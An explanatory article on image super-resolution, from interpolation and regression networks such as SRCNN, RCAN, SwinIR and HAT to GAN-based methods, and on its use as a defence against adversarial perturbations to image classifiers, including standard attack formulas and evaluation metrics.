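# Image super-resolution and adversarial perturbations: how upscaling rebuilds detail, what it removes and how it is attacked

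## Resolution, adversarial perturbations and how both are measured

Image super-resolution estimates a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one using a method that adds detail, usually a trained neural network. Upscaling is a broader term for any enlargement, including the plain interpolation that a photo viewer performs when someone zooms in. The scale factor is the ratio of output width to input width, so a factor of 4 gives an image with 16 times as many pixels. Super-resolution is used in medical imaging, satellite pictures, microscopy and video, and *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution* (2025), a survey, lists separate reviews for several of these.

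Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed a quite different use of super-resolution in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed putting a super-resolution network in front of an image classifier to undo adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make a model give a wrong output. Processing an input at test time to remove such a change is called purification. Judging the idea requires terms from both image restoration and machine-learning security.

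### What a small image leaves open

Most work on super-resolution starts from one account of how a small image comes about. A lens or a resizing program blurs a sharp image, a sampler keeps every s-th pixel in each direction, and noise creeps in. With the letters changed to avoid clashes later, the model in *Deep LoRA-Unfolding Networks for Image Restoration* (2026) is

L = (H ∗ k)↓s + e

where H is the sharp image, L the small one, k the blur kernel (a grid of weights that mixes each pixel with its neighbours), ∗ the convolution that slides this grid over the image, ↓s the sampling at scale factor s, and e the noise. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) adds JPEG compression as a last step. Many experiments go the other way and simply shrink images by bicubic interpolation, a standard resizing formula.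 The choice matters, as *Crafting Query-Aware Selective Attention for Single Image Super-Resolution* (2025) points out, because it fixes what the network assumes about how its input lost detail.

Super-resolution must invert this model, which has no unique solution because the sharp image has more pixels than the small one. If the sharp image H is a list of m numbers and the small image L is a list of n numbers, then blurring is multiplication by an m × m matrix B, sampling is multiplication by an n × m matrix D, and L = DBH + e, where e is noise. Since m = s²n for a scale factor s, a factor of 4 means 16 unknowns for every known value. A grey image of 64 × 64 pixels gives 4,096 equations for the 65,536 pixels of its 256 × 256 original. Even without noise, there are at least 61,440 independent directions in which the large image can change without altering the small one.

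Suppose the blur averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels and the sampler keeps one value per block, here 100. That value could come from sixteen pixels of 100, from an edge with eight pixels of 60 beside eight of 140, or from a checkerboard of the same two values, and there is no way to tell which from the small image alone. Each known pixel has to yield 4 pixels at a factor of 2 and 64 at a factor of 8, so the range of possible originals grows quickly. The lost information is mainly high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel such as edges and texture, and *CEM-TUDASR* (2026) accordingly calls the inversion severely ill-posed. Any detail in the enlarged image therefore comes partly from what the method assumes or has learned about images in general.

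### Perturbations, budgets and the gradient-sign attack

Let x be a clean image that a classifier correctly labels y. An attacker looks for a perturbation ρ that keeps x + ρ close to x but changes the label the classifier gives it. The attack is targeted if the new label must be a particular one, and untargeted if any wrong label counts. Closeness is usually measured by the max norm of ρ, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of this norm. Pixel values in ordinary images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8 levels. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.

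*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a neural network, to explain why such small perturbations are enough. If the sum has N inputs and the weights have average magnitude w, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the result by εwN. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with every weight at ±0.01 and ε = 8/255, the result moves by about 47. Random noise of the same size at every pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by about 0.12. The damage thus depends far more on the perturbation's pattern than on its size, and a filter can be of some use just by disrupting that pattern.

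For a real network the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J(x, y) is the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Its gradient ∇J shows, for each pixel value, whether an increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far each pixel value moves. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%. Their preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε does not convert directly to levels on the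 0–255 scale.

The sign in front of ε can be confusing because it depends on whether the attack is targeted. The targeted version subtracts, to lower the loss for the label the attacker wants, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives it in that form. The untargeted version adds. Mustafa and colleagues have this right in their formula, but their text describes the step as a move against the gradient.

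Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single leap by many small steps:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) }

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size, one level in their experiments. Clip keeps every value between x − ε and x + ε, and between 0 and 255, so the total change never exceeds the budget. The method, usually called I-FGSM, computes a fresh gradient after each step, so it finds finer patterns than the single step does. Kurakin and colleagues ran both methods against Inception v3, an image classifier, on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. FGSM halved the share of photographs for which the top-ranked label was correct, even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but its larger perturbations also made the pictures hard for people to recognise. The iterated attacks caused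 more misclassifications and left the content recognisable. Later tests of purification mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), the same loop with Clip written as a projection onto the set of allowed images.

The other attacks that matter for super-resolution differ in how they search:

- MI-FGSM carries gradients over from earlier steps as momentum, which steadies the direction.
- DI²-FGSM resizes and pads the image at random before it takes a gradient, so that the result carries over better to other models; MDI²-FGSM adds momentum to this.
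- DeepFool pushes an image across the classifier's nearest decision boundary and seeks the smallest ℓ2 change (the square root of the summed squared changes).
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, or C&W, minimises the size of the change together with a penalty on the true label's lead over its best rival.
- AutoAttack runs a fixed ensemble of attacks that need no tuning.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and works by querying the model many times.
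- DiffAttack and DiffHammer target purifiers built on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in steps.
- BPDA puts a smooth stand-in where a defence has no usable gradient, and EOT, from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), averages gradients over random transformations.

### What the attacker knows

When a filter F precedes a classifier C, the same attack algorithm can target either of two functions. The loss on the classifier's output is written J(C(x′), y).

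A defence-unaware attack picks x′ to maximise J(C(x′), y).

A defence-aware attack picks x′ to maximise J(C(F(x′)), y).

Whether or not the attacker accounts for the defence, the system under attack computes C(F(x′)), applying the processing step F to the perturbed image x′ before the classifier C. A defence-unaware attacker may know every weight of C but optimises the perturbation without F, so it has to remain effective after a step it wasn't designed for. A defence-aware attacker takes F into account from the start.

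Papers use different names for the defence-unaware and defence-aware settings. Mustafa and colleagues call the defence-unaware setting "gray-box", and so does *Purify++* (2023), where the attacker has full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the purifier. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021), however, a "gray-box" attacker trains a copy of the defence and attacks the copy together with the classifier, which is much closer to defence-aware. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack on the classifier alone "preprocessor-blind", a term it credits to *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021). It calls defence-aware attacks "adaptive". Other papers often call them "white-box", but many authors also use that term for an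 attacker who knows the classifier completely and the filter not at all.

The meaning of "black-box" also varies. Mustafa and colleagues use it for perturbations computed on one classifier and tried on another, while Park and colleagues use it for Square Attack. Checking which function the attacker differentiated is safer than relying on the label.

Researchers disagree about how much weight each setting deserves. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, concentrate on the preprocessor-blind case because they consider it close to how attackers really work, with little interaction beyond probing a model. They treat full access to the classifier and defence as the worst case, and report that every purifier they tested struggled in it. The worst case must count for more in a security claim, because a defence that depends on attackers not knowing about it fails once they find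 out.

### Measuring the image

The oldest yardstick for a restored image is peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by 8 levels, up or down, the MSE is 8² = 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or about 30.1 dB. Halving the change to 4 levels raises the PSNR by 6 dB, and doubling it to 16 lowers it by 6 dB. No perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can have a PSNR below 30.1 dB, since none can have a larger MSE. An FGSM image has almost exactly this minimum PSNR because the attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full 8 levels. PSNR doesn't measure the pattern of the changes, so brightening the entire photograph by 8 levels or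 adding random noise of ±8 gives the same result, though neither follows the pattern an attacker would choose.

It also matches human judgement poorly. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, took one photograph of a boat and damaged it in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 (about 24.9 dB). The versions looked drastically different in quality. Their alternative, structural similarity or SSIM, compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and structure. Up to small constants that keep the denominators away from zero, it is the product

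SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] · [2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] · [σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean levels of the two patches, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ their covariance, which measures how far the pixels rise and fall together. Averaging over patches gives the score for the image; identical images score 1, the maximum. The boat with a uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99, the blurred one 0.71 and the JPEG-compressed one 0.69.

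Learned perceptual distance, known as LPIPS, goes further and compares what a neural network computes from the images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it as

d = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

For each layer l of the network and each position p in that layer's grid of height Hₗ and width Wₗ, aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the normalised activations for the two images. The weights wₗ, fitted to human judgements, multiply the difference between the activations channel by channel (⊙), and the distance is the sum of the squared results. A lower distance means the images are more alike. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch and two damaged versions of it and asked which version was nearer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Pixel distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the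 time and SSIM 63.1%, while features from three standard classifiers, before any fitting, matched them between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time.

LPIPS is an improvement for judging upscalers, but it needs care with adversarial images because it relies on the same kind of network that the perturbations fool. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that network features cannot track perceptual distance faithfully if two images that look identical end up in different classes. A large LPIPS value may therefore reflect a change in the network's features without any visible change in the image.

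### Measuring the classifier

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a specific attack, and it is meaningful only when reported with the attack's name, its budget and what the attacker knows about the defence. Both should be measured on the complete system, including the filter, because a filter that corrects errors on attacked images can also cause errors on clean ones.

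The choice of test images also affects the reported accuracy. Mustafa and colleagues tested each model on 5,000 photographs that it classified correctly without a defence, so their ResNet-50 (a widely used classifier) starts at 100% clean accuracy. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 starts at 76.13%. An accuracy of 74% would therefore be a drop of 26 percentage points in the first study but only about 2 in the second.

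The term "destruction rate" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the share of successful adversarial images that stop fooling the classifier after a transformation. Mustafa and colleagues use it to mean accuracy after the defence. If a classifier labels 30 of 100 attacked images correctly, and a filter raises that to 90 while keeping the original 30 correct, accuracy is 90%. The filter has corrected 60 of the 70 images that fooled the classifier, so the destruction rate as first defined is 86%.

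Randomized filters need a stricter measure of robustness, because an attacker can resubmit the same image until one attempt succeeds. Collaert and colleagues submit each adversarial image ten times. They report average robust accuracy, which is the mean over the ten tries, and a worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly every time. If each try had an independent 90% chance of being classified correctly, the average would be 90% and the worst case about 35%.

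Robust accuracy shows whether upscaling removes a perturbation aimed at a classifier. An attacker can also try to attack the upscaler itself, with a small change to the input that ruins or alters the enlarged image. A super-resolution network has gradients like any other network, so the formulas above apply to it once J measures damage to the output image, which can be done with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

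## Enlarging an image by interpolation and regression networks

Interpolation computes each new pixel of an enlarged image from nearby known pixels with a fixed formula. A regression network, trained to minimise average pixel error, also uses patterns learned from hundreds or thousands of other photographs.

### Interpolation

Take a row of four pixels with the values 60, 60, 140, 140, which crosses an edge from dark to light, and double its length. The new row covers the same width, so the centre of each new pixel lies a quarter of an old pixel away from the nearest old centre. The three standard formulas give:

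- Nearest neighbour: 60, 60, 60, 60, 140, 140, 140, 140
- Linear: 60, 60, 60, 80, 120, 140, 140, 140
- Cubic: 60, 58, 54, 76, 124, 146, 142, 140

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest known pixel. Edges stay hard, but every old pixel becomes a visible block and slanting lines look jagged. Linear interpolation weights the two closest pixels by distance, so the fourth new pixel gets ¾ · 60 + ¼ · 140 = 80, and the edge softens into a ramp. Cubic interpolation uses four neighbours. For the same pixel, a common version weights them by −0.070, 0.867, 0.227 and −0.023, which gives 76. The negative weights make the edge steeper than in linear interpolation, but they also produce the values 54 and 146, which lie outside the original range and appear as a faint halo. For a whole image, a program applies the formula along the rows and then along the columns, so bilinear interpolation uses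 4 known pixels for each new one and bicubic uses 16.

None of the three adds new detail, because their weights depend only on the new pixel's position, not on the picture's content. The small row could have come from averaging pairs of pixels in the row 40, 80, 40, 80, 120, 160, 120, 160, and no weighted sum of the four averages can recover that fine stripe pattern.

Bicubic interpolation is the usual baseline for more advanced upscaling methods. Lim, Son and colleagues (2017) report in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* that, at a scale factor of 4, it has a PSNR of 28.42 dB on Set5, a test set of five pictures, and 23.14 dB on Urban100, a set of 100 photographs of buildings with many fine, repeated lines.

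### Inside a regression network

The developer makes training pairs by shrinking sharp photographs. The small version is the input and the original is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Lim and colleagues used 800 photographs from DIV2K, a collection made for this purpose, and shrank them by bicubic interpolation. They cut 48 × 48 pixel patches from the small versions and matching patches from the originals (192 × 192 pixels at factor 4), then randomly flipped and rotated the pairs for variety.

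The network, written G here, turns a small patch L into an estimate of the sharp patch H. A common loss is the average absolute difference over all N pixel values p:

loss = (1/N) · Σₚ |G(L)ₚ − Hₚ|

Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number. *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Dong, Loy and colleagues, 2015) used squared differences to train SRCNN, the first convolutional network for the task. Squared differences seem the more natural choice because PSNR depends on the squared error, but Lim and colleagues found that training converged better with absolute differences. The gain was small. At factor 2 their test network went from 34.40 to 34.44 dB, and at factor 4 both versions reached 28.92 dB. Squared error also favours blurred texture, for reasons discussed with generative networks.

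Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) presented the network RCAN in *Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Residual Channel Attention Networks*. A 64 × 64 colour image, for example, enters RCAN as a block of 64 × 64 × 3 numbers. The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers around every position. The result is a block of 64 × 64 × 64 numbers, with 64 features at each position instead of three colours. Dong and colleagues found that several of the filters SRCNN had learned in its first layer resembled edge detectors for different directions, and that one picked out texture.

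A long chain of residual blocks then refines the features. In its plain form, each block computes

y = x + W₂ ∗ max(0, W₁ ∗ x)

where x is the incoming block of features, W₁ and W₂ are two sets of 3 × 3 filters, ∗ is convolution, and max(0, ·) sets negative values to zero. The block adds a correction to x instead of replacing it, so a block with little to contribute can leave its input almost unchanged. That makes long chains trainable. Each convolution also lets information travel one pixel further, so ten blocks with two convolutions each extend the reach of a feature by 20 pixels in every direction. Finally, a long skip connection adds the very first features to the output of the chain. The smooth parts of the picture, which the small image already contains, can bypass the chain this way, and the blocks in between can work on the missing detail.

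So far the grid still measures 64 × 64. Every position on it must now supply a 4 × 4 square of the large image, and 16 pixels in three colours make 48 numbers. In the simplest design, a last convolution produces 48 channels and a fixed rule lays them out:

out(4i + a, 4j + b, c) = in(i, j, 16c + 4a + b)

Here i and j are the row and column on the small grid, a and b run from 0 to 3 and give the place within the square, and c runs from 0 to 2 and gives the colour. For example, position (10, 20) fills rows 40 to 43 and columns 80 to 83. Both grids hold 196,608 numbers, since 64 × 64 × 48 equals 256 × 256 × 3. For a scale factor s, the network needs 3s² channels. This rearrangement, known as pixel shuffle or sub-pixel convolution, moves the numbers predicted by the preceding convolution without changing them. RCAN rearranges channels of features rather than colours, then applies one more convolution,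 with three filters, on the large grid, which can even out differences between neighbouring squares.

Enlarging the image at the end of the network saves a lot of computation. SRCNN first enlarged its input by bicubic interpolation and then ran every layer on the large grid, where each convolution takes 16 times as many multiplications as on the original grid when the scale factor is 4.

The detail in the output is a prediction. If a certain arrangement of small-image pixels usually came from a sharp slanting edge in the training photographs, the network produces a sharp slanting edge. This prediction can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that several earlier networks drew crisp lines in the wrong direction when enlarging a building photograph from Urban100.

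### From SRCNN to HAT

SRCNN has three layers. The first extracts features from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the second transforms them, and the third assembles the output image. The basic version has only 8,032 weights. A larger one, with wider filters in the middle layer, reached 30.49 dB on Set5 at factor 4, about 2 dB above bicubic interpolation. Dong and colleagues also trained the basic version on 395,909 images instead of 91, but this raised its result at factor 3 only from 32.39 to 32.52 dB. A five-layer version still had not overtaken the three-layer one after a week of training, and they left the reason open.

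*Accurate Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Convolutional Networks* (2015) points out that SRCNN had to carry the whole picture through to its last layer as well as work out the missing detail, and that carrying the picture took up training time. The paper's network, VDSR, predicts only the difference between the interpolated picture and the sharp one, then adds the interpolated picture back at the end. With this change, a 20-layer network trained well, and PSNR on Set5 rose to 31.35 dB.

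EDSR, by Lim and colleagues, took its residual blocks from networks for image classification and removed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features to a common average and spread. The rescaling discards information about the range of values, which matters when the output is an image. *A Deep Journey into Super-resolution* (2019), a survey, says that removing this layer and some activation layers brought substantial improvements. The measurements in the EDSR paper suggest that the benefit was mostly indirect. On DIV2K at factor 4, the network without batch normalisation scored 28.94 dB, against 28.92 dB for its predecessor of the same size, but it needed about 40% less memory during training. This made room for a much larger network, with 32 blocks of 256 channels and 43 million weights, which scored 29.25 dB. Networks this wide tend to become unstable in training, so each block multiplies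 its correction by 0.1 before adding it.

RCAN is deep rather than wide, with 200 residual blocks in ten groups and more than 400 convolutional layers, but only 64 channels and 16 million weights. Its name comes from channel attention, a small side calculation in every block. The block averages each of its 64 channels over the whole image, reduces the 64 averages to 4 numbers, expands these to 64 again and turns each into a factor between 0 and 1. It then multiplies every channel by its factor, so channels full of edges can contribute more than channels that hold flat areas.

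The extra skip connections improved RCAN far more than attention did. Zhang and colleagues trained 400-layer versions with and without each part and compared them on Set5 at factor 2. The network reached 37.45 dB with neither part, 37.52 dB with attention alone, 37.87 dB with the extra skip connections alone, and 37.90 dB with both.

In all these networks a convolution applies the same filter weights at every position, whatever the picture shows there. SwinIR, by Liang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *SwinIR*, computes much of its weighting from the picture itself. It divides the features into windows of 8 × 8 pixels, and within each window calculates

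softmax(QKᵀ/√d + P) · V

The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the features of each of the 64 pixels, and these vectors form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying one pixel's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second pixel is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores in a workable range, and P adds a learned preference for certain relative positions. Softmax turns each pixel's 64 scores into weights that add up to 1, and the pixel's output is the weighted sum of the 64 values. Every second layer shifts the windows by 4 pixels so that information can cross their borders.

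Trained on the same 800 photographs as RCAN, SwinIR scored 32.72 dB on Set5, against RCAN's 32.63, using 11.8 million weights. When Liang and colleagues added a second collection of photographs, Flickr2K, the score rose to 32.92 dB. More than two thirds of SwinIR's total gain over RCAN on Set5 therefore came from the extra photographs. SwinIR is slower than RCAN, taking 1.1 seconds instead of 0.2 for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

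In *HAT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced which input pixels influenced a given part of the output and found that SwinIR used fewer of them than RCAN, although it scored better. They also saw a block pattern in SwinIR's intermediate features that matched the size of its windows. These findings led to their own network, which has windows of 16 × 16 pixels, a channel-attention branch alongside the window attention, and an extra layer in which each window also attends to a margin around itself. On Urban100 at factor 4, the larger windows alone raised PSNR from 27.45 to 27.81 dB, and the other two additions raised it to 27.97 dB. A SwinIR enlarged to roughly the same amount of computation reached only 27.58 dB, so size alone does not explain the gain. Training HAT first on ImageNet and then on the usual photographs raised its PSNR to 28.28 dB, according to an earlier version of the work,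 *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer* (2022).

The table gives PSNR on the brightness channel for upscaling by a factor of 4. The HAT row is for the version without ImageNet training, so that its training data match those of the second SwinIR row.

| Method | Main change | Set5 (dB) | Urban100 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | fixed formula | 28.42 | 23.14 |
| SRCNN | three learned layers | 30.48 | 24.52 |
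| VDSR | 20 layers, predicts only the missing detail | 31.35 | 25.18 |
| EDSR | wide residual blocks without normalisation | 32.46 | 26.64 |
| RCAN | over 400 layers, channel attention | 32.63 | 26.82 |
| SwinIR, DIV2K only | attention within windows | 32.72 | 27.07 |
| SwinIR, with Flickr2K | more training photographs | 32.92 | 27.45 |
| HAT, with Flickr2K | larger and overlapping windows | 33.04 | 27.97 |

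The total gain on Set5 is 4.6 dB, which cuts the mean squared error to roughly a third. VDSR had achieved more than half of that gain by 2015. Since EDSR, the gains have been larger on Urban100 (1.3 dB) than on Set5 (0.6 dB). This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that using a wider area of the image helps with repeated textures, because a row of windows that is unreadable in one place may be clearer in another.

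### The state of the field in 2026

The NTIRE challenge, a yearly competition at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, provides the newest comparison on equal terms. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 valid entries. Each enlarged the same 100 DIV2K test images, which the organisers had shrunk by a factor of 4 with bicubic interpolation. The winning team, SamsungAICamera, reached 33.73 dB and the runner-up 33.45 dB. Third place was far behind at 31.98 dB, and 18 entries passed 30 dB. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above, which come from different pictures.

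The best scores in the NTIRE super-resolution challenge are rising more slowly after a large gain in 2025. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (x4)* (2025) reports that the best score rose by 1.5 dB, from 31.94 dB in 2024 to 33.46 dB in 2025. The 2026 winner improved on that by less than 0.3 dB. Chen and colleagues describe pre-trained networks such as HAT and SwinIR as the dominant choice, with teams innovating mostly in fine-tuning and in how they run the finished network.

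The two leading entries used very different methods. SamsungAICamera combined a HAT-based network with a convolutional module for fine detail and trained the whole model for about 480 hours, mostly on two million of its own pictures. The runner-up took a weighted average of the outputs of two published networks, with no further training. One of these networks also processed flipped and rotated copies of each image, reversed those changes in the results and averaged them, a method called self-ensemble that Lim and colleagues had used for EDSR. Someone choosing an upscaler can therefore get within 0.3 dB of the best entry with off-the-shelf weights, provided that the images were shrunk by bicubic interpolation.

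The challenge ranks entries by perceived realism as well as by PSNR, and the team that came second for realism was 25th by PSNR, with 25.61 dB. Speed also matters, for instance when an upscaler has to process every image before it reaches a classifier. *The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate contest in which networks had to reach about 27 dB on a harder set of images and then competed on running time, number of weights and number of operations.

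### Why real photographs are harder

A regression network learns to undo the kind of shrinking that produced its training pairs. For example, when a clean photograph is shrunk with bicubic interpolation, a sharp edge between pixel values of 60 and 140 spans about a pixel in the result. Nearly every small fluctuation in the shrunken image is real texture, because the original contained little noise.

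Camera images follow neither rule. The lens may spread the same sharp edge over four pixels, say 60, 80, 120, 140. In the training pairs, such a ramp came from an edge that really was soft, so the network keeps it soft. The sensor also adds noise, and JPEG compression adds small blocks and ripples. A network trained only on clean pairs treats these as faint texture and sharpens them along with everything else.

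From the start, developers have tried to match the training data to the images a network will enlarge. When Dong and colleagues compared SRCNN with a method that assumed a different blur, they trained a separate SRCNN for that blur to make the comparison fair. Liang and colleagues retrained SwinIR for real photographs on pairs made with BSRGAN's method, which simulates more realistic damage, and also changed the loss. The retrained version gave clean, sharp edges where ESRGAN, a network trained on bicubic pairs, produced artefacts. They could show this only by eye, because a real low-resolution photograph has no sharp original to measure against. One team in the 2026 challenge built its training pairs with a similar method from the Real-ESRGAN project, which mixes various blurs, two kinds of noise and JPEG compression.

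The challenge report by Chen and colleagues is more optimistic, saying that models trained in the bicubic setting often generalise well to more complex damage. This fits best with the retraining if it refers to the architectures, or to the trained weights as a starting point for further training. A bicubic-trained network is unlikely to work well when applied directly to a phone picture, and its benchmark score is a poor guide to its performance there.

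### Several frames, a reference picture, any scale factor

**Multi-frame super-resolution** combines several pictures of the same scene, and it is the one approach here that recovers detail by measurement. It works because the camera moves slightly between frames, so each frame samples the scene at different points. In the matrix notation used earlier for a single image, where B blurs, D samples and e is noise, frame number k is

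Lₖ = D·B·Mₖ·H + eₖ

and Mₖ shifts the sharp image H to where it lay in that frame. At factor 4, where a single frame leaves 16 unknowns per equation, sixteen frames offset from one another by quarter pixels in both directions supply as many equations as there are unknowns. The equations need not all be independent, though, and if the lens blurs a fine pattern away completely, no number of frames will restore it. The method also has to estimate the shifts to a fraction of a pixel, which fails where people or leaves move between frames, and frames without any shift only reduce the noise. Many current systems use a trained network to merge the frames, so their output can mix measured detail with predicted detail.

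**Reference-based super-resolution** borrows texture from a second, sharp picture of something similar, such as another photograph of the same building. The network computes features for both pictures, finds the parts of the reference that best match each part of the small image, and blends their texture into the result. Dai and Jiang (2026), in *RefSR-Adv*, tested four such networks at factor 4 on CUFED5, a set of 126 groups of pictures whose references vary in similarity. In the versions trained only on pixel error, PSNR rose from 26.99 dB for TTSR, an early design, to 28.77 dB for SSMTF, the most recent. Part of the gain may come from using a more detailed reference, since TTSR shrinks it before use and SSMTF works at its full resolution. The borrowed texture is real but comes from another picture, so if the reference shows a different inscription or face, a convincing match can add the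 wrong detail. An attacker can also target the network through the reference picture.

**Arbitrary-scale super-resolution** lets one network enlarge an image by any factor. Pixel rearrangement needs 3s² channels, so the designer has to fix the scale factor s in advance as a whole number. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual alternative, which goes back to a method called LIIF. An encoder turns the small image into features once. A second, smaller network then uses these features to compute the colour at any pair of coordinates, whole or fractional. To enlarge a 64 × 64 image by 3.5, the program computes the colour at 224 × 224 = 50,176 points. At factor 30 it computes almost 3.7 million, since the number of points grows with the square of the factor. Later versions describe local texture by its frequencies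 or use attention to weight the surrounding features. Choosing a larger factor adds no information about the scene, because all the colours still come from the same 4,096 pixels and whatever the network learned in training.

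## Enlarging an image with generative networks

### One pixel, two possible originals

Suppose that sharp two-pixel patches come in only two equally common kinds, (0, 1) and (1, 0), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Averaging shrinks either patch to a single pixel of 0.5, so the small image is the same for both. To minimise the expected squared error, a network has to output (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel is then off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. This flat grey never occurs among the originals, and in a whole photograph the same averaging causes blur.

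A network that picks one of the two sharp patches at random is right half the time and off by 1 at both pixels the other half. Its expected squared error is 0.5 per pixel, twice that of the grey patch, so its PSNR is 3 dB lower, even though its outputs look just like real patches. Many regression networks are trained on absolute error instead, but this doesn't solve the problem. In this example, every value between 0 and 1 has the same expected absolute error, so the loss doesn't favour sharp patches over grey. If 60% of the originals were (0, 1), the network would minimize its expected error by always producing (0, 1) and never the other patch.

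Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. They measure distortion as the average error between output and original, and realism as the distance d between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real images. The distance has a concrete meaning if d is the total variation distance. A perfect judge, shown an image that is equally likely to be real or an output, then guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½d. Such a judge would always recognise the grey patch, would be right 75% of the time about a network that always answers (0, 1), and could only toss a coin over the random pick. The best realism possible at a given distortion D is

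P(D) = min d(p_real, p_output)  subject to  average distortion ≤ D

where the minimum runs over every method that sees only the small image. The theorem states that P(D) never increases as D grows, and that the curve is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as the usual choices are. It holds for any distortion measure, including SSIM and distances between network features. On the curve itself, a method can gain accuracy only by losing realism. A method that is some way off the curve can still improve both.

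Blau and Michaeli also put a limit on the price. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible error, or 3 dB, and a method reaches it by drawing at random from the originals that fit the small image, each with its proper probability. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve for squared error, a 2021 result by Freirich and colleagues:

D = D* + (P* − P)²  for P between 0 and P*

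D* is the smallest possible error, P is the Wasserstein distance between the outputs and real images (roughly, how far the pixels would have to move to make the outputs realistic), and P* is that distance for the least-squares answer. In the example, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5. A network that picks at random between the half-contrast patches (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) has P = 0.25 and an error of 0.3125. Compared with the least-squares answer, this halves the distance to real images and raises the error by 1 dB. Eliminating the remaining distance raises the error by another 2 dB.

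Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods for 4× upscaling and found none that was both very accurate and very realistic. The most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, which is close to the theorem's 3 dB limit on the loss caused by the trade-off between accuracy and realism. In the 2026 NTIRE challenge, the entry ranked second for realism was about 8 dB behind the PSNR winner, so the trade-off can explain less than half of that gap.

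### Training against a discriminator

Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G enlarges the small image L, while the discriminator R looks at a sharp image and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph. Their system, SRGAN, uses two losses:

discriminator loss = −log R(H) − log(1 − R(G(L)))

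generator loss = ‖φ(H) − φ(G(L))‖² + 0.001 · (−log R(G(L)))

The discriminator's loss is low when it scores the real photograph H near 1 and the enlarged image near 0. The first term of the generator's loss compares features φ, taken from a deep layer of the image classifier VGG-19 and averaged over positions, so the output has to show the same content without matching every pixel. The second term falls as the discriminator's score for the enlarged image rises. In the two-pixel example, a discriminator soon learns to give grey patches low scores because they are never real, and its gradient pushes the generator towards one of the sharp patches. However, SRGAN's generator has no random input, so it always produces the same output from the same small image.

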